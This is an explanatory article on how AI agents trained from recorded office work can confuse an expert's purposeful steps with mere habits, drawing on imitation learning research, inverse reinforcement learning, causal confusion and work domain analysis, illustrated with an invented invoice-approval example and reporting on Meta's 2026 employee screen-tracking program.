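# Separating expert intent from expert habit when learning from professional demonstrations

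## Goals, habits and recorded work

A demonstration is a record of a person doing a task, used to teach a person or a machine. Apprentices have always learned by watching, and engineers have trained machines from demonstrations since at least the 1980s. AI companies now apply the idea to office work by recording professionals at their computers and using the recordings to train or prompt agents. Agents are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, often by operating ordinary software through screen, mouse and keyboard. The raw recording, called a trace, is an ordered sequence of screenshots, clicks and keystrokes.

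Some steps in a trace serve the goal of the work, while others are only one person's way of doing it. A learner that cannot tell them apart may copy a quirk or leave out an important step that looked like one. People who train other people met this problem long before AI developers did, and much of the work on it comes from human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and with one another. Human-factors researchers developed cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for finding out what people notice, judge and decide while doing skilled work. One of these is the critical decision method, an interview that takes an expert repeatedly through one real, difficult incident. Human-factors researchers also use work domain analysis, which describes a workplace's purposes, functions and limits independently of how any one person works in it.

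### Copying actions and inferring goals

A machine can learn from a demonstration by copying what the expert did. The training data are pairs of a situation (the state) and what the expert did in it (the action). For office work, the state might be the current screen and the action the next click. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, write such a dataset as D = {(sᵢ, aᵢ)}. The learner uses it to approximate the expert's policy, which gives the probability of each possible action in every state. If the data contain only states, as in a screen video without the input log, the learner must also infer which actions produced the changes between them.

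ALVINN, a driving system that Carnegie Mellon University presented in 1988, was an early success. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes how the system's small neural network learned to turn camera images directly into driving actions. Its training did not specify the purpose of driving.

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the expert's goal instead of copying the expert's actions. The developer assumes that the expert was pursuing some reward, a numerical score for how desirable a course of events is, and searches for a reward function under which the demonstrated behavior is close to the best available. The learner then looks for the policy π that maximizes J(π), the expected total reward. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis distinguish between asking how the expert solves a task and asking why the expert behaves that way.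 Both surveys treat the two approaches as branches of imitation learning, and Osa and colleagues call the direct copying of actions behavioral cloning. "Imitation learning" can also refer to copying alone, a narrower sense that is more useful when the contrast with goals matters.

Knowing the goal helps most when circumstances change. Osa and colleagues give the example of a four-legged robot learning where to put its feet. If it learns only the distribution of the demonstrated footsteps, it has little guidance on different ground, but if it recovers a reward that reflects which footholds are stable, it can choose new ones there. Osa and colleagues say that recovering the reward can be interpreted as inferring the expert's intent.

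Inverse reinforcement learning may not separate an expert's purposes from the expert's quirks, because it assumes that the demonstrations are at least approximately optimal for the reward being inferred. An action that the expert performs for no current reason still counts as evidence about the reward, and the learner may end up with a goal that nobody has. In an experiment summarized by Osa and colleagues, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng applied the method to a driving simulator, using a single demonstration of 1,200 samples. When the expert drove in a different style, the learner drove in that style too. This was a success for the method, and style may be just what one wants to reproduce in a simulator, but it also means that an inferred reward can include a good deal besides the purpose of the journey.

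The same problem affects copying more directly. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that a copying agent is not generally meant to outperform its expert, and that flawed experts can introduce bias or errors into the data, which the agent then repeats. Osa and colleagues observed that recordings contain unnecessary motions that a robot should not imitate, and in 2018 they still listed detecting and removing these motions as an open problem.

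### An invented example: approving invoices

In this invented example, an accounts-payable specialist approves supplier invoices. A recording of the work shows five actions but not the reasons for them, which are in the middle column of the table.

| What the specialist does | Why | What happens if an agent leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the purchase order before the invoice | Personal order of working | Nothing, as long as the agent still compares the two documents |
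| Copies the invoice total into a text file | The company's old software sometimes lost entries; the current software does not | Nothing |
| Phones the supplier when its bank details change | Fraud check | A forged request can send the payment to a thief |
| Holds invoices until 3 pm | The day's exchange rates arrive then | The agent converts foreign invoices at an old rate |
| Colors a row yellow | Signal to a colleague | The colleague does not get the signal |

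Someone who had only the recording might well rank these actions wrongly, because copying a total into a separate file looks like careful bookkeeping and holding finished invoices until mid-afternoon looks like procrastination.

### Intent, habit and the terms around them

Intent is the goal an action serves, whether or not the person can state it. The intent of the phone call is to make sure that the supplier, not an impostor, asked for the change of bank details. The call would serve that goal even if the specialist were following a predecessor's rule and had never thought about fraud. Intent in this sense covers only the goals of particular actions, not everything a person wants.

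A habit is an action that a person repeats because the situation triggers it, even when it no longer serves the goal. Psychologists count an action as a habit if it persists after its outcome has lost its value. This is stricter than everyday usage, which covers almost anything people do regularly.

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson ran the classic experiments with rats in the early 1980s. A rat first learns to press a lever for sugar pellets. Then, away from the lever, the experimenter gives the rat an aversion to the pellets by pairing them with a drug that causes nausea. Finally the rat gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers pellets, so the rat can't learn during the test that pressing leads to something unpleasant, and its behavior must come from what it learned before. A rat that presses less is taking the value of the outcome into account, while one that presses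 as much as before is acting out of habit. In an experiment that Adams published in 1982, rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less, while rats that had earned 500 kept pressing.

The evidence that long practice turns actions into habits is weaker in people. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that they tried five times to produce such habits in human volunteers through longer training and failed each time. Twenty years of work in accounts payable therefore don't prove that a given step has become a habit.

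By the psychologists' criterion, copying the total into a text file in the invoice example is a habit. The spare copy was useful while the old software lost entries, but the specialist kept making it after the company replaced the software and the copy lost its value. The wait until 3 pm has not been through such a change. If the exchange rates began to arrive at noon and the specialist still waited until three, the wait would be a habit, at least by then. Workplaces seldom provide such a clean experiment, but researchers can base field tests on the same idea.

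An idiosyncrasy is something one person does from habit or preference that the task does not require. The text file is an idiosyncrasy, and so is opening the purchase order first. A convention is a way of working that a group shares, and the task may or may not require it. The yellow row is a convention between two people. The task requires that the colleague get the message, but a note would work as well as the color if the colleague knew to look for it. An agent that replaced the color with a note on its own initiative would have understood the intent but broken the arrangement between the two colleagues.

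Tacit knowledge, a term from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, is knowledge that a person uses but cannot fully put into words. An experienced specialist may sense that an invoice is wrong before they can say why. In a trace, this might appear only as a pause of a few seconds before a click. Asking specialists to explain their steps is therefore an unreliable way to separate intent from habit, because they may give no reason for a step that has a very good one.

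People often confuse whether a habitual action is automatic with whether it is necessary. An action is automatic if the person does it with little thought, and necessary if the task requires it. A specialist who has phoned suppliers for years may reach for the phone with hardly a thought on seeing a new account number, but the company needs the call as much as it did on the specialist's first day. Skilled work is full of actions that are both automatic and necessary, such as a driver's mirror checks.

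Deliberate actions can also be unnecessary. The specialist may have chosen the order of the documents on purpose, reasoning that someone who first sees what the company ordered is less easily swayed by what the supplier charges. But a colleague who opens the invoice first and compares it just as carefully will approve the same invoices. Evidence of how much attention the expert paid to a step, such as speed, fluency or the expert's own report of having thought about it, therefore does not decide whether a learner should keep that step. A learner that kept every deliberate step would turn one person's preference into a rule, and it could lose the fraud check if it also dropped every automatic step.

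### Two errors and what they cost

A learner can misjudge a step in two ways. It can copy a habit as if the task required it (a wrongly kept step), as when an agent in the invoice example maintains the text file. It can also leave out a necessary step because the step looked like a habit (a wrongly dropped step), as when an agent stops phoning suppliers.

The two errors do different kinds of harm. Suppose, with equally invented figures, that the agent handles 10,000 invoices a year and takes two seconds to copy each total. Keeping that unnecessary step wastes less than six hours of machine time. Suppose also that bank details change on ten of those invoices, and that one of the changes is a fraud worth $40,000. An agent that has dropped the phone call loses the $40,000. A reviewer who opens the text file can see the unnecessary copying at any time, but the other 9,999 payments look normal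 without the call, so its absence shows only when the rare case it was meant for occurs.

This suggests keeping a step when in doubt. That is a sensible starting point for a cautious developer, but wrongly kept steps can cause problems. The text file puts payment data in a second place, outside the controls of the accounting system. The agent may also stop altogether on a computer where the file does not exist. And once the agent works for the whole department, a step left over from one person's routine becomes part of everyone's procedure, and nobody remembers where it came from.

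Keeping the step is also less safe than it seems, because an agent can copy an action exactly and miss its purpose. Suppose the exchange rates start to arrive at 4 pm. An agent that has learned "wait until three" will still release invoices at three, using yesterday's rates. It reproduces the recorded behavior to the minute but drops the necessary step, which was to wait for the rates. Osa and colleagues describe the reverse case in robotics, in which a robot wrongly keeps a step. A human demonstrator steers around an obstacle that the robot's sensors do not detect, and the robot learns to make the same detour, which was necessary for the demonstrator, even where there is no obstacle.

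### Who records people at work

Several companies now gather this kind of material on a large scale. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies and pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $130 each. *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in January 2026 OpenAI was asking contractors, through the data firm Handshake AI, to upload real presentations and spreadsheets from earlier jobs after removing confidential material. A finished spreadsheet records the result of the work but few of the actions that led to it.

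In April 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced the Model Capability Initiative, software that logs mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes on the work computers of its employees in the United States and takes occasional screenshots. Leistner (2026) reported in *Meta to track staff’s keystrokes and clicks to train its AI, report* that the software covered several hundred sites, including Google, Slack and GitHub. Employees could not opt out. Meta promised to use the data only for AI training and not for performance reviews.

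Meta's stated purpose was to improve its models at basic operations they struggled with, such as using drop-down menus and keyboard shortcuts. A spokesperson told Roytburg that "our models need real examples of how people actually use" computers. When a model is learning to use a menu, it hardly matters whose habits the recording contains. But the company's leaders had broader aims. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes an internal memo in which Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, described a future where agents "primarily do the work" and employees direct and review them. According to DIGIT, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told a staff meeting in May that "AI models learn from watching really smart people do things", and rated Meta's staff above the contractors it could hire.

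The difference between a fraud check and a leftover text file matters a great deal for an agent that will do the work itself. Yet the April memo told employees they could help simply by doing their daily work, which produces a log of actions without reasons. Zuckerberg also assured staff that Meta removed content as far as possible. This protects privacy but can also remove clues to intent. For example, a phone call made after a supplier's message is harder to explain without the text of that message.

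More than 1,800 Meta employees eventually signed a petition to scrap the program, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). They feared that it would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some expected the data to help build systems that would replace them. In June Meta let employees pause the logging for up to 30 minutes at a time, but the protesters called this insufficient.

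Then the data leaked inside the company. Outlook Business reported that Meta learned of the flaw on June 18 and that a first patch failed to secure the data. According to Quartz (2026), the material open to the entire workforce included private conversations, transcriptions and performance-related data and, by one employee's account, personal tax and medical records. Meta rated the incident 2 on an internal scale from 0 (most severe) to 5. On June 22 it announced a pause, saying it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data.

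The program was still suspended in mid-September 2026, according to Business Standard. Meta says it has not canceled the program and has indicated that participation would be optional if it returned. The company has not explained how it used the recordings it had already collected, or whether it trained any model on them.

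## Why a recording does not show which actions matter

What people do depends on both what they want and how they go about getting it, and a recording shows only the two combined. A specialist who holds invoices until 3 pm may be waiting for the exchange rates or may have always done it that way. When several explanations predict exactly the same data, nobody can use the data to choose between them, which statisticians call an identification problem. Unlike a shortage of data, this problem can't be solved by collecting more data of the same kind.

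### One record, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put the problem in symbols. R is a person's reward function and π the person's policy. Between them stands a planner, p, which turns a reward function into a policy and so contains all of the person's skill, biases and habits. The person's behavior is then

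p(R) = π.

The observer wants to know the reward function R but sees only the policy π, and does not know the planner p that connects them. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the best case for the observer, who knows π perfectly and can predict the person's action in every situation. Even then, every reward function remains possible. For any R, there is a planner that ignores its input and always produces π, so p(R) = π and the pair (p, R) fits the record.

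The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. They construct three absurd pairs that fit the record and are about as simple as the simplest pair that fits. The right-hand column applies them to the invoice example.

| Planner | Reward | What the pair would mean for the invoice specialist |
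|---|---|---|
| Always produces π | 0 for everything | The specialist wants nothing and runs through a fixed routine |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the specialist does, 0 for anything else | The specialist wants every step for its own sake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the specialist does, 0 for anything else | The specialist dislikes every step and always does the most disliked thing |

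An agent that treated every recorded step as routine would have no reason to keep the phone call to the supplier, while one that treated every step as a goal would maintain the text file forever. These are extreme cases of wrongly dropping a step and wrongly keeping one.

The absurd pairs are simple because, given a program for π, each takes only a few more lines of code. The true pair also yields π, by applying p to R, so its program can't be much shorter than a program for π or the programs for the absurd pairs. It is probably much longer, because it must also specify how far the person's choices depart from their interests. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A true account of those people would have to include the size of this effect and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

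That last step is an informal argument, which Armstrong and Mindermann label a conjecture, and the rest holds only for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. But one part of the result requires very few assumptions. If (p, R) fits the record, so does (−p, −R), which describes a person who wants the exact opposite and pursues it backwards. The second program is longer by little more than two minus signs, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a goal from its reverse.

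### What assumptions about people restore

People routinely infer one another's goals and often agree about them, so they must be relying on something besides observation and a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call it normative assumptions, meaning shared beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior.

Such assumptions can be fairly modest. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) assumes that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks and is close to optimal. Consistent planning alone is not enough, because the same actions could come from someone who has the opposite goal and consistently plans to fail at it. The researchers simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator moving around small grids on which a few squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned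 perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or easily tempted by a nearby reward, and each kind also had a version that made random errors. A neural network learned the planner and the rewards together. When the network started out as a near-optimal planner, planning perfectly for the rewards it inferred would collect 86.4% of the available reward on average, compared with 2.6% without that start.

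A wrong assumption about the demonstrator can be almost as bad as making no assumption. When the demonstrator's only flaw was random error, a learner that assumed perfect planning achieved 8.5%, while one that assumed random error achieved 90.7%.

The demonstrators were synthetic and the problems were toy ones, but the results support the view that a little knowledge of people makes much of the inference possible again. They are less encouraging about individual steps, because the score measures whether the inferred goals lead to good results overall. In the invoice example, a learner could score nearly full marks while still valuing the text file, since the copying takes only two seconds. Assuming that experts act near-optimally encourages this mistake because it makes their habits look purposeful.

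Skalse and Abate (2024) later worked out which reward functions remain possible under each standard model of how people choose, in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They found that the remaining ambiguity is harmless if the agent works in the same environment as the expert, but is not guaranteed to be harmless in a new one. They also found that slightly wrong assumptions about how heavily the expert discounts the future, or about what the expert's actions lead to, can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. For example, an observer who wrongly believed that the exchange rates arrived at 9 am might conclude from the six-hour delay that the specialist values delay.

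Demonstrators may also still be learning the job, a case that Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) analyzed in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. If the observer assumes only that the demonstrator's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero over time, the observer can work out the best action, but no method can guarantee a good estimate of how much better it is than the alternatives.

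An observer can learn more if the demonstrator's choices follow Boltzmann rationality, a common model of error in which the probability of an action a is proportional to exp(βR(a)). Here R(a) is the action's reward, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Under this model, mistakes are informative because their frequency depends on the difference in reward between the options. If β is 1 and someone picks one of two options nine times as often as the other, that difference is ln 9, or about 2.2. If a specialist never skips the call to the supplier, the observer can infer only a rough lower limit on what the call is worth.

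### Forty identical days

Suppose that in 40 of 40 recordings the specialist waits until 3 pm, and that the exchange-rate feed arrives at 3 pm on every one of those days. Let F be the hypothesis that the specialist waits for the rate feed, and H the hypothesis that the wait is a habit. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the data are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

P(F | data) / P(H | data) = [P(F) / P(H)] × [P(data | F) / P(data | H)]

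Both hypotheses predict the wait equally well. If each gives it a probability of 0.98 on any one day, the likelihood ratio over all 40 days is (0.98 / 0.98)⁴⁰ = 1. An observer who started at even odds is still at even odds after eight weeks of recordings.

Then one day the feed arrives at 1 pm, and the specialist starts processing invoices shortly afterwards. Suppose the probability of early processing on such a day is 0.9 rather than 1 under F, because the specialist might be at lunch and miss the feed, and 0.1 rather than 0 under H, because someone who works by habit sometimes has to leave early. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so even odds become 9 to 1 in favor of the feed, a probability of 90%. An observer who had thought habit four times as likely would now favor the feed by 9 to 4, or about 69%. If the specialist had waited until three anyway, the odds would have shifted toward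 habit by the same factor of 9.

The 40 ordinary days show that the specialist doesn't start work at random times. But both explanations fit all 40 days, so those days can't show which is right. One day on which the explanations predict different behavior would do more to settle the question than any number of further days on which they predict the same behavior. Adams's experiment with the rats relied on the same principle.

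The calculation works only if the trace records when the feed arrived; otherwise the observer sees an unexplained early start. It also compares only two hypotheses. A specialist who waits until three even though the rates are in may be doing so because the treasurer releases funds at that hour, so a wait that does not depend on the rates may still be necessary.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) contains a general proof that repetition cannot help. If two possible worlds produce identical records but call for different actions, any procedure that uses only the records must behave the same way in both. Its chances of choosing correctly in each world therefore add up to at most 1, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time. This is true however long the records are. The procedure can do better with a reliable statement from the person,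 an intervention that makes the worlds produce different records, or a good reason to exclude one of the worlds.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that economists face the same problem when they estimate people's preferences from their choices. Denmark, for example, has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied so little that researchers could not tell directly from past data how Danes would respond to a lower one. To make up for this lack of variation, they assumed that car owners act rationally on stable preferences. They then estimated those preferences under the high tax and simulated what would happen under other rates.

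Researchers can also create variation on purpose. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much an expert's best behavior in a given environment would change if each part of the reward changed. If changing some part would not affect the behavior at all, no number of demonstrations in that environment can reveal that part. This is the case as long as the rates always arrive at three, because the specialist behaves the same way whether the reward depends on the rates or on the clock. Earlier theory had shown that demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can remove this kind of ambiguity, and *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had explored letting the learner choose the environments. Villin and colleagues' method first has the expert demonstrate the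 task in every available environment, then repeatedly returns to the one with the most left to reveal. It learned equally transferable rewards from as few as a fifth of the demonstrations needed by the methods it was compared with.

However, Villin and colleagues assume that the expert acts optimally apart from a known amount of random error. Their guarantees weaken in proportion to how far the expert falls short of this, and a habit is one way of falling short. If the specialist still waits until three when the rates come at one, the method will infer a preference for three o'clock, even if the wait is only a habit. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that when the planner is unknown, watching the person in more environments need not show whether the cause is preference or habit. The developer has still learned that the specialist is waiting for a set time rather than for the rates, and knows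 to ask about it.

### Causal confusion

A system that copies actions without inferring goals faces another form of the identification problem. It learns which features of a situation accompany each action, and it may rely on a feature that merely accompanies the action. This is now generally called causal confusion, after de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine's 2019 paper *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*.

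"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. An imitator that sees the dashboard can learn to predict braking in the recordings from the light alone. It then fails on the road because it waits for the light before braking, and the light comes on only when it brakes. An imitator that cannot see the dashboard drives better, despite having less information, because it has to attend to the pedestrian in front of the car.

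de Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in five standard tests: a car that has to climb a hill, a simulated one-legged robot and three Atari games. They trained identical neural networks on the same demonstrations, but some of the networks also saw the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. All the networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings that they had not trained on. When they had to act for themselves, those with the additional information needed many more demonstrations to do equally well, or never did. In Pong, the better-informed network predicted the expert more accurately and played worse.

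Dequan Wang and colleagues had seen the same pattern in a realistic driving simulator, and de Haan and colleagues reprint their results. An imitator given the car's recent path predicted held-out demonstrations better than one without it. But it drove little more than half as far as the other and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4.

So a developer cannot detect causal confusion by checking how well an agent predicts more recordings of the same kind. In the invoice example, the total always appears in the text file before the specialist approves the invoice. An agent might learn to approve an invoice because its total is in the file, without comparing it with the purchase order, and would still match the recordings perfectly. If the developer removed the useless step of copying totals into the file, the agent might stop approving invoices.

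As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues trained a single network that could base its actions on any subset of its input features. With n features there are 2ⁿ subsets, each a different guess about what the expert responds to. The system then narrowed down the guesses, either by asking the expert what to do in situations where the guesses led to different actions or by trying them out and measuring the total reward. In the hill-climbing and one-legged-robot tests, tens of trial runs were enough to identify the true causes. Asking the expert helped in those two tests but not in the Atari games. Both methods need more than recordings. The trial runs also need a measure of success, so somebody must already know a good deal about the goal.

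Researchers have since found ways to do with less, usually by assuming more:

- *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) dealt with the common case in which the imitator simply repeats the expert's previous action. Knowing the misleading feature in advance made trial runs unnecessary.
- Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, varied the state in which a system starts and used the results to hide misleading features from the imitator. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the method never hides a feature that really influences the expert, and tried it on two simple control tasks.
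- *GABRIL* (2025) used records of where people looked to guide the imitator's attention. A trace contains no such information, so a company would have to add eye tracking.

Causal confusion can also occur when a system learns goals instead of actions. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), researchers found it in three robot tasks in which a system inferred the reward from people's choices between pairs of examples. It occurred even when the system had many choices to learn from.

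### Separating the parts of a demonstration by statistics

Some methods try to remove unnecessary material from demonstrations without interviewing the expert. *Extraneousness-Aware Imitation Learning* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2022) addresses interruptions, such as a cook wiping away sweat while cutting potatoes. Its system first learns to represent video frames so that those from the same stage of the task look alike across videos. During training, it matches a frame to the closest one in another video, then matches that one back to the first video, and counts an error if it doesn't return to the starting frame. The system then combines matches across the videos to decide which frames correspond, discards those with no counterpart, and trains an imitator on the rest.

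This worked well on two tasks with a real robot arm, using only 20 videos of each. In reaching for a paper cup, filtering reduced the irrelevant share of the frames from 34.6% to 9.6% and raised the success rate from 40% to 80%. In pushing an object to a target, the irrelevant share fell from 39.4% to 4.1% and the success rate rose from 10% to 75%. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

The method assumes that more than half of each video is relevant and, more importantly, that the relevant parts resemble one another across videos while the irrelevant parts do not. The simulated tests met this condition because the researchers inserted the irrelevant movements at random moments. But the specialist's leftover habit of copying the total into the text file occurs at the same point for every invoice, so it lines up across recordings and the filter would probably keep it. The filter would probably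 drop the fraud check, a call to the supplier, because it happens on only ten invoices out of 10,000 and has no counterpart in most recordings. Recordings of several specialists would help to expose one person's habits, even if their ways of working conflicted, but the filter would still keep a needless convention that all of them followed.

Oishi, Sakaino and Tsuji (2025), in *Imitation Learning Based on Disentangled Representation Learning of Behavioral Characteristics*, tried to separate the manner of an action from the task itself. They wanted to adjust a robot's speed and pressure while it wiped a whiteboard. They compressed short stretches of demonstrated movement into three numbers and trained the system so that one would represent pressure and another speed, leaving the third free. The training relied on the demonstrator to label movements as slow, moderate or fast and as weak, moderate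 or strong.

With one type of network, the labels gave good control over speed. The number for speed had an error score of 0.22, while without the labels none of the three numbers had a score below 1.06. Control over pressure improved less, and changing the number for pressure also affected the speed. With a second type of network, the numbers did not correspond to the labels as intended. In a further test, the robot had to pick up a block and put it down on the left, in the center or on the right. It completed the task but mostly did not follow the instructions about speed and place.

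The labels make the separation possible, so this method does need input from the expert, though only one word per movement. Oishi and colleagues also had to decide beforehand that speed and pressure were matters of manner. That is reasonable for wiping a whiteboard. In accounts payable, someone might just as reasonably treat the time of day when the specialist processes invoices as a matter of manner, and an agent set to "fast" would then convert foreign invoices at yesterday's rates.

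## Mapping what the work requires: work domain analysis

Work domain analysis maps what a workplace has to achieve, with what equipment and under what rules, before considering what particular workers do. An analyst can use this map to recover some of what a recording leaves out. For example, someone who has mapped an accounts-payable office can ask what a recorded phone call contributes to the office's goals.

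Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, developed the method with colleagues at Risø National Laboratory over years of studies in process plants, electronics workshops, hospitals, libraries and factories. They wanted to design information systems for people who have to adapt when conditions change, and a record of current routines was not enough for that. In *Taxonomy for Cognitive Work Analysis*, Rasmussen, Pejtersen and Schmidt (1990) wrote that the work may determine what to do, but "how to do it very often is a matter of personal choice". They pictured a worker moving within a space with three boundaries: the results the workplace can accept, the means available and the worker's own abilities. Inside that space, people choose by their own criteria, such as saving time, having less to remember or having fun. The invoice specialist's order of opening documents is such a choice, but skipping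 the fraud check would cross a boundary.

Kim Vicente's 1999 book *Cognitive Work Analysis* presented Rasmussen's framework in five phases, starting with work domain analysis. Both men concentrated on theory. *Work Domain Analysis* (Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan, 2005) added a practical procedure, illustrated with an ordinary home. Someone who watches a household for a week may see people come in only through the front door, but a map of the doors and windows also shows how the residents could get in without their keys. Likewise, a map of the invoice office includes whatever the company needs to confirm a change of bank details, even if no supplier changes banks during the weeks of recording.

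### Five levels of description

The analysis mainly produces an abstraction hierarchy, which describes a workplace at five levels, each in different terms. The examples in the table come from Naikar and colleagues' model of a home.

| Level | What it describes | In a home |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purposes | Why the workplace exists, and the limits that the outside world places on it | Shelter, well-being, residential laws |
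| Values and priority measures | Criteria for judging progress toward the purposes and for dividing resources among the functions | Weekly income above expenses by a set amount; a limit on hours of chores |
| Purpose-related functions | What the workplace has to do to achieve its purposes | Meals, rest, housework |
| Object-related processes | What the objects can and cannot do | Heating, cooling, washing |
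| Physical objects | The things themselves and their layout | Stove, fridge, dishwasher |

Many publications use older names that Rasmussen devised for process control. In that scheme, the middle three levels are abstract function, generalized function and physical function. Rasmussen came to regard the five levels as necessary and sufficient. Vicente saw no reason to expect the same five in every workplace, but most published models use those five.

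Analysts link each entry to entries in the levels above and below it. The upward links show why the workplace has it, and the downward links show how the workplace achieves it. Most entries have several links in each direction. For example, cooking at home saves money but takes time, and workers can choose how to heat a meal because a stove, a microwave and an oven can all do it.

Vicente held that these links should connect things and functions, not steps. For example, the hierarchy would include a fireplace as a means of keeping warm, but not the action of lighting it. Many of Rasmussen's own examples are less strict. Vicente's version is better suited to finding habits, because a map that already contained the specialist's routine could not be an independent standard for judging it. However, his version makes extra work for the developer, who has to identify the object or function involved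 in each recorded step and follow the links up from there.

### Building the hierarchy

The analyst starts by deciding what the analysis is for and where the workplace ends. In the invoice example, a boundary around the specialist's desk would exclude the colleague who looks for yellow rows, and coloring a row would then appear to have no purpose.

The boundaries of the system being analyzed can be hard to draw. *Context and Complexity in Telemedicine Evaluation* describes an analysis of hospital teams that perform ERCP, a procedure for examining and treating the bile and pancreatic ducts through an endoscope. The teams controlled only some of their resources, so the researchers could not divide the system along organizational lines. Instead, they modeled the hospital in outline and the ERCP work in detail. Invoice work would probably need a similar approach, with accounts payable modeled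 in detail and the treasury, the purchasing department and the suppliers in outline.

The next task is to gather information. The hospital researchers entered findings from interviews, observations and documents into one large spreadsheet and sorted them by level. For an invoice office, useful documents would include the payment policy, supplier contracts, software manuals, audit findings and reports of past frauds. Some may contain reasons for the office's routines that the current staff have never heard. Rasmussen and colleagues pointed out that people work out a routine under certain constraints and then repeat it without thinking about them, so the people who follow a routine often don't know the constraints behind it.

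Analysts fill in each level by asking a question about it. *Supporting Decision-Making About Patient Mobility in the Intensive Care Unit* uses a simple set: why the unit exists, how the staff know that it is achieving its purposes, what functions this requires, what the unit's resources do, and what those resources are. In *Effective Use of Key Questions and Keywords for Work Domain Analysis*, Oh and Ham (2018) revised a longer list by Naikar and colleagues. They found that the questions for the two lowest levels were too closely tied to engineering, and extended them from physical objects to "conceptual entities". Office work needs this change because handling an invoice depends more on conceptual entities, such as an exchange rate or a credit limit, than on physical objects such as a desk.

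People usually answer by describing particular occasions, and the analyst has to sort what they say into levels. Naikar and colleagues imagine a resident who boiled pasta because it was late and pasta cooks quickly. Boiling pasta is an instance of cooking, which is a function. The lateness concerns time, which is a measure, and the pot and stove are objects. The hierarchy contains "cooking" rather than "boiling pasta" because the general category also covers meals that nobody has made yet. Beginners often place "boiling pasta" one level below "cooking", which adds detail but does not explain what makes cooking possible.

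Naikar and colleagues build the hierarchy in three rounds and then validate it. In the second round they use field observations, interviews and walkthroughs of the work. Practitioners can correct successive drafts, as two surgeons and a project manager did in another ERCP study, *Modeling the Implementation Context of a Telemedicine Service*. The analyst can also check the hierarchy against unusual situations. In the invoice office, the analyst could ask what would happen if the exchange-rate feed failed, if a supplier sent two invoices for one order, or if the colleague who reads the yellow rows went on leave. If staff would respond to a failed feed by looking up a bank's published rates, and the hierarchy omits those rates, the analyst adds them.

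Naikar and colleagues say that the analysis can be slow and laborious even for experts. But because the hierarchy does not depend on any one worker or day, a developer can reuse it for every demonstration from that office until the workplace changes.

### Tracing the five invoice steps

Suppose the purpose of the invoice office is to pay suppliers what the company owes them, within accounting and tax law. The table shows a small hierarchy below that purpose. Each row runs from an object on the left to a measure on the right, so the entries to the right of an item explain why it is there, and the entries to its left explain how it is achieved.

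| Object | What it can do | Function | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase order and invoice | Show what the company ordered and what the supplier charges | Comparing the charge with the order | Share of payments that match an order |
| Telephone and the supplier's number on file | Reach the supplier by a route that a forger does not control | Confirming who will get the money | Losses to fraud |
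| Exchange-rate feed | Supplies the day's rates at 3 pm | Converting foreign amounts | Conversion errors |
| Shared spreadsheet | Displays marks that colleagues can see | Passing work on | Invoices left waiting |
| Accounting software | Stores entries | Keeping records | Completeness of the records |

The phone call to the supplier has a complete path, however rarely it is made. The telephone gives the specialist an independent route to the supplier, so the specialist can confirm who will get the money, and the company loses less to fraud.

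The wait until 3 pm also has a path, but it starts from the rate feed rather than the time of day, so an agent should be told to convert at the day's rates once they arrive. The path covers only foreign invoices. If the specialist also holds domestic invoices until 3 pm, that part of the wait has no path, and it may be a habit or may have a reason the analyst missed.

A single recorded step can have a necessary part and an unnecessary one. The specialist needs to open the purchase order to compare it with the charge, so opening it can be traced through the hierarchy to the purpose. Opening it first is unnecessary, because nothing in the hierarchy depends on which of the two documents the specialist reads first.

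Coloring the row yellow passes work on to a colleague, so it has a path through the shared spreadsheet.

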